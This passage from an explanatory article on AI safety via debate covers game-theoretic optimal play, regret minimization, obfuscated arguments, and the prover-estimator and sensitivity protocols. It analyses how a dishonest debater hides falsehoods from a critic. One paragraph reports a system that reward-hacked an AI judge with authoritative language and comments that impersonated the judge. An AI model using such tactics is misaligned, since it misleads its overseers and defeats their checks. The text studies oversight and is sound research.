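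Let y be the probability that the critic tests step 2. The test catches a falsehood in step 1 with probability 1 − y and one in step 2 with probability y/2. The critic chooses y to maximize the smaller of these probabilities, which is largest when the two are equal. This happens at y = 2/3, where both are again 1/3. So under optimal play, the debater puts the falsehood in step 2 with probability 2/3, the critic tests step 2 with probability 2/3, and the test catches the falsehood with probability 1/3.

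The critic tests step 2 more often because the test is weaker there. If the critic tested both steps equally often, the debater could always put the falsehood in step 2 and be caught only a quarter of the time. If the debater chose the step by tossing a fair coin, the critic could always test step 1 and catch the falsehood half the time.

If the critic could see which step was false, it would always test that step. The debater would then always put the falsehood in step 2, where the test would catch it half the time. The critic would catch it just as often if it couldn't see the falsehood but knew the debater always put it in step 2. The debater therefore benefits from hidden information only if it randomizes.

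The same calculation works for longer arguments with exactly one false step. If a test of step i catches a falsehood there with probability dᵢ, the critic should test each step with a probability proportional to 1/dᵢ. It then catches the falsehood with probability

1 / (1/d₁ + 1/d₂ + … + 1/dₙ).

With ten steps and perfect tests, this is 1/10.

We can add a hidden coin toss to see how a strategy depends on the record. The judge tosses a fair coin before the argument and shows it only to the debater. If it lands heads, the test of step 2 works half the time, as before. If it lands tails, the test always works. The debater now has two possible records and needs a distribution for each:

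- After heads, it always puts the falsehood in step 2.
- After tails, it puts the falsehood in step 2 with probability 1/4.

The critic sees the same record whichever way the coin lands, and tests each step half the time. If it tests step 1, it can catch the falsehood only after tails, with probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. If it tests step 2, the probability is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4, which is also 3/8. If the critic could see the coin too, it would catch the falsehood with probability 5/12.

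An optimal critic may fail to exploit a debater's mistake. Suppose that in the original two-step game, the debater accidentally reveals that step 1 is false. The critic could then be certain of catching the falsehood by testing step 1. But if it still tests step 2 two thirds of the time, it catches the falsehood one third of the time, which is the most any strategy can guarantee. Its strategy is therefore still max-min, and we need a refinement such as quasi-perfect equilibrium to rule it out. Irving and colleagues describe a related risk that, during training, debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to answer dishonest arguments, and then lose when such arguments reappear.

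### Optimal play and honest play

In the two-step game, the dishonest debater's optimal strategy is to lie in a way that succeeds two times out of three. The theorems about max-min strategies describe how to win under the judge's rules. Whether the winner is also right depends on how the protocol is designed.

A designer could improve the two-step protocol by requiring five separate arguments for the conclusion and rejecting it if any of them fails. If true arguments always pass, this rule never rejects an honest debater's conclusion. A critic that chooses its tests independently catches a dishonest debater with probability at least 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 0.87. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) measures a rule's error as the probability that the debater who should lose wins. For a false conclusion, the five-argument rule reduces this error from 2/3 to about 0.13.

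Irving and colleagues base their case for debate on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If the claim holds, they hope that in every equilibrium both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. But they treat the claim as an empirical question about each setting, and they point out that debate can't help a judge learn which side of a coin is up if the coin stays covered.

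*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) makes a more general objection. It compares zero-sum debate with cheap talk, a game in which the sender wants to persuade the receiver and sending a message doesn't itself change either player's payoff. Such games can have a "babbling equilibrium", in which the messages carry no information, so the judge might as well ignore them. This is a serious problem if the judge can't check anything. In the prime-counting debate, however, the judge checks the last claim, so a false count loses.

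Kovařík and Carey show that optimal play can lead to a wrong answer even if nobody is allowed to lie. In their model, the debaters know every feature of the world, while the judge knows only how likely each feature is. The debaters give answers between 0 and 1 and then take turns revealing true features. A debater scores higher the closer its answer is to the judge's final belief and the farther its opponent's answer is from it.

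Suppose the question is whether exactly one of two features is present, and the judge considers each feature equally likely to be present or absent. Each debater may reveal one feature. If one reveals the first feature, the other can reveal something irrelevant, so the judge's belief stays at 1/2. The only optimal answer is therefore 1/2, although the true answer is 0 or 1. If each debater could reveal two features, either could settle the question by revealing both, and the truth would be the only optimal answer.

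Short debates can also mislead when each argument is independent evidence. Suppose the judge begins with even odds on "yes". Two arguments for "yes" would multiply the odds by 8 and by 2, and two for "no" would each divide them by 4. All four together would leave the odds even, which is a probability of 1/2. But if each debater may make only one argument, both will use their strongest, and the judge will end up with odds of 2 to 1. The only optimal answer is then 2/3.

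In other cases, many answers are optimal. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of features are present, and the judge expects almost all of them to be absent when they are really present. Each feature a debater reveals then moves the judge's belief from near 0 to near 1 or back, and the last debater to speak can decide where it ends up. If the speaking order is random, almost every answer between 0 and 1 is optimal. Kovařík and Carey conclude from this that a debate is probably a poor guide to the truth if reversing the speaking order changes the payoffs a lot.

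There is some experimental evidence that an opponent helps keep a trained system honest. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a system trained alone against an AI judge learned to win approval for incorrect answers by using authoritative language, declaring problems flawed, and inserting comments that impersonated the judge. With debate training, accuracy on validation problems stayed near its peak instead of declining. This supports using a critic, but it doesn't show that the trained debaters were close to optimal.

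### Learning to play a game with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies

No trained system can store a table with an entry for every possible record. In his talk *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, Hazan (2023) estimated that a debate has perhaps 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies and said that none of the standard algorithms in his book would work. Those algorithms need at least one step for each strategy.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, instead use an AI model to search for good replies. They treat the model as an oracle that returns the best reply to the opponent's past play. An exact best reply isn't enough, because it can be predictable. In heads-or-tails with the coin covered, if player 1 knows that the guesser always names the side that has come up most often, the guesser can be wrong every time.

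The remedy is to add noise. Before each round, an algorithm called Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader gives every action a random bonus. It then plays the action with the highest sum of past payoffs and bonus. With N actions, its expected regret after T rounds is at most proportional to

√(T ln N).

For N = 2¹⁰⁰⁰, ln N is about 693. Ignoring the constant factor, the average regret falls to 0.1 after about 70,000 rounds. In a zero-sum game, if both players have low regret, their average strategies are close to optimal, as with CFR. Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm for a stronger kind of regret, which matters mainly in games that aren't zero-sum.

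The theorem assumes that the oracle can find the best of all N noisy totals in a single step. A language model can produce a good reply, but that reply isn't guaranteed to be the best. Hazan said the algorithm was not yet practical, though he thought its use of randomness could improve debates.

Chen and colleagues tested that idea on 100 reading-comprehension questions from the easier part of the QuALITY dataset. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo played both debaters and the judge, but only the debaters could read the passage. One argued for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one, for up to five rounds. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer. The researchers added noise to the probabilities the debaters saw, to their choice of words, or to both.

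With both kinds of noise, the judge chose the correct answer more often than without noise (p = 0.045 in a one-tailed test) and declined to answer less often (p = 0.035). This evidence is weak because the experiment compared three noisy versions with the control on several outcomes. The experiment also tested noisy play by an existing model, not whether a learning algorithm brings debaters closer to optimal strategies.

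The theory also leaves out that, in practice, debaters may have to learn how the judge decides. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that Chen and colleagues assume a fixed payoff matrix, which the oracle can search. Debaters who don't know how the judge decides may be unable to find a winning strategy even if one exists.

In Lechner and colleagues' model, a new question arrives in each round. One debater proposes an answer, both argue, and both then see the verdict but not the true answer. In some cases, opposed debaters can't learn to answer correctly, while cooperating debaters can learn to after a constant number of mistakes. A cooperating critic raises objections to learn how the judge decides rather than to win. So strategies that are optimal when both debaters know the judge's rule may be poor for discovering it.

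Wrong verdicts from the judge make learning even harder. For any constant d above 1, Lechner and colleagues construct cases where a deterministic learner makes at most d mistakes if every verdict is correct, but at least a constant times dk mistakes if k verdicts are wrong. In ordinary online learning, the number of mistakes can stay close to k when k is large.

It is also hard to tell when training has finished. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* notes that the win rate between two debaters can stay constant while both are still changing, so the experimenters also matched each debater against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. These matches can reveal continued learning but can't measure exploitability.

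### When neither debater can find the flaw

The opponent in the prime-counting debate has to know which half contains the error. A debater with unlimited computation can always work this out, but a real one may not be able to. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a debater claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows the number isn't prime, but neither can find a factor, so the opponent doesn't know which range to challenge.

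In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) change the critic's task from finding the false claim to estimating probabilities. The prover answers the question and divides its argument into q smaller claims. The critic, called the estimator, gives probabilities for these claims, and the prover earns points by correctly saying whether an estimate is too high or too low. The prover then picks one of the claims, and the debate continues on it. At the last level, human judgment replaces the estimates.

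Suppose there are ten claims, exactly one is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator can say that one is false and give each claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true claim, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides a falsehood in the same way at the next level, the error shrinks to about 0.01. The prover therefore gains little from an argument whose flaw it can't find.

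The main theorem has one guarantee for each side. It uses a number ρ that measures how sensitive an argument is to small errors. If each of the smaller claims is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. An honest prover that can answer all the smaller claims in such an argument can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) over d levels. Against any prover strategy, there is an estimator that holds the average payoff to at most

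P(the prover's answer is correct) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a small error. The estimator's size is proportional to q · 2^(3q) · nd²/η², where n is the length of the question. This is measured in steps that may each consult the prover's own strategy. The factor 2^(3q) is 64 for two claims but more than a billion for ten, so arguments must have few parts at each level.

The first version of this theorem was wrong because it defined sensitivity using conditional probabilities. The corrected version, dated July 23, 2026, uses the probability of error in each claim separately.

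The theorem also leads to a different kind of equilibrium, the Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses a best reply. By the minimax theorem, the order doesn't matter when both players can use every mixed strategy. But here the strategies are individual programs of limited size, and the proof constructs the estimator only after fixing the prover, so the prover has to lead. If the conditions on the arguments hold for almost all questions, the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε in every approximate equilibrium of this kind, where ε is now a small number that the conditions specify.

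Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover, so that the prover always trains against something close to a best reply. This is sensible advice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will succeed. It shows only that a good estimator of limited size exists, and the proof constructs that estimator by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers, which aren't available during training.

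*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) generalizes the two-step example by giving the critic a strategy that doesn't depend on the opponent's. Suppose a conclusion is true only if a majority of 99 papers support it, and a debater claims that 66 do. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 claims must be false. A critic that doesn't know which claims are false can pick one of the 66 at random and will find a false one with probability at least 17/66, or about 1/4. If the debater had claimed that only 50 papers support the conclusion, a single false claim could change the result, and the critic's chance of finding it could be as low as 1/50.

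For other kinds of argument, the critic can solve a small linear program to find how often to pick each claim. The program's value is the same ρ as before, and the critic finds a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the critic wins at once by showing that the argument is too sensitive. Otherwise, the debate continues on the claim the critic picked. Over d levels, the critic exposes a false conclusion with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With 99 claims at each of three levels and ρ = 4, this lower bound is 1/64, so the chance that 300 repetitions all miss the error is less than 1%. Checking every bottom-level claim would take 970,299 checks.

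Li, Xun and colleagues describe honesty in this protocol as a dominant strategy for both debaters. In a single run, the critic's strategy is closer to a max-min strategy, because another strategy could do better against an opponent that always hid its errors in the same place. But after enough repetitions, the critic is almost certain to beat any dishonest opponent, so no other strategy can do much better.

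The argument about prime factors still fails under this protocol. A single false range changes the conclusion, so ρ equals the number of ranges, and a critic can reject the argument as too sensitive even if the number is prime. An honest debater would therefore need a different kind of argument. Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on sensitive arguments if it can only obtain human judgments one at a time. For an argument whose bottom-level claims are all different, reliably finding an error takes a number of judgments at least proportional to ρᵈ.
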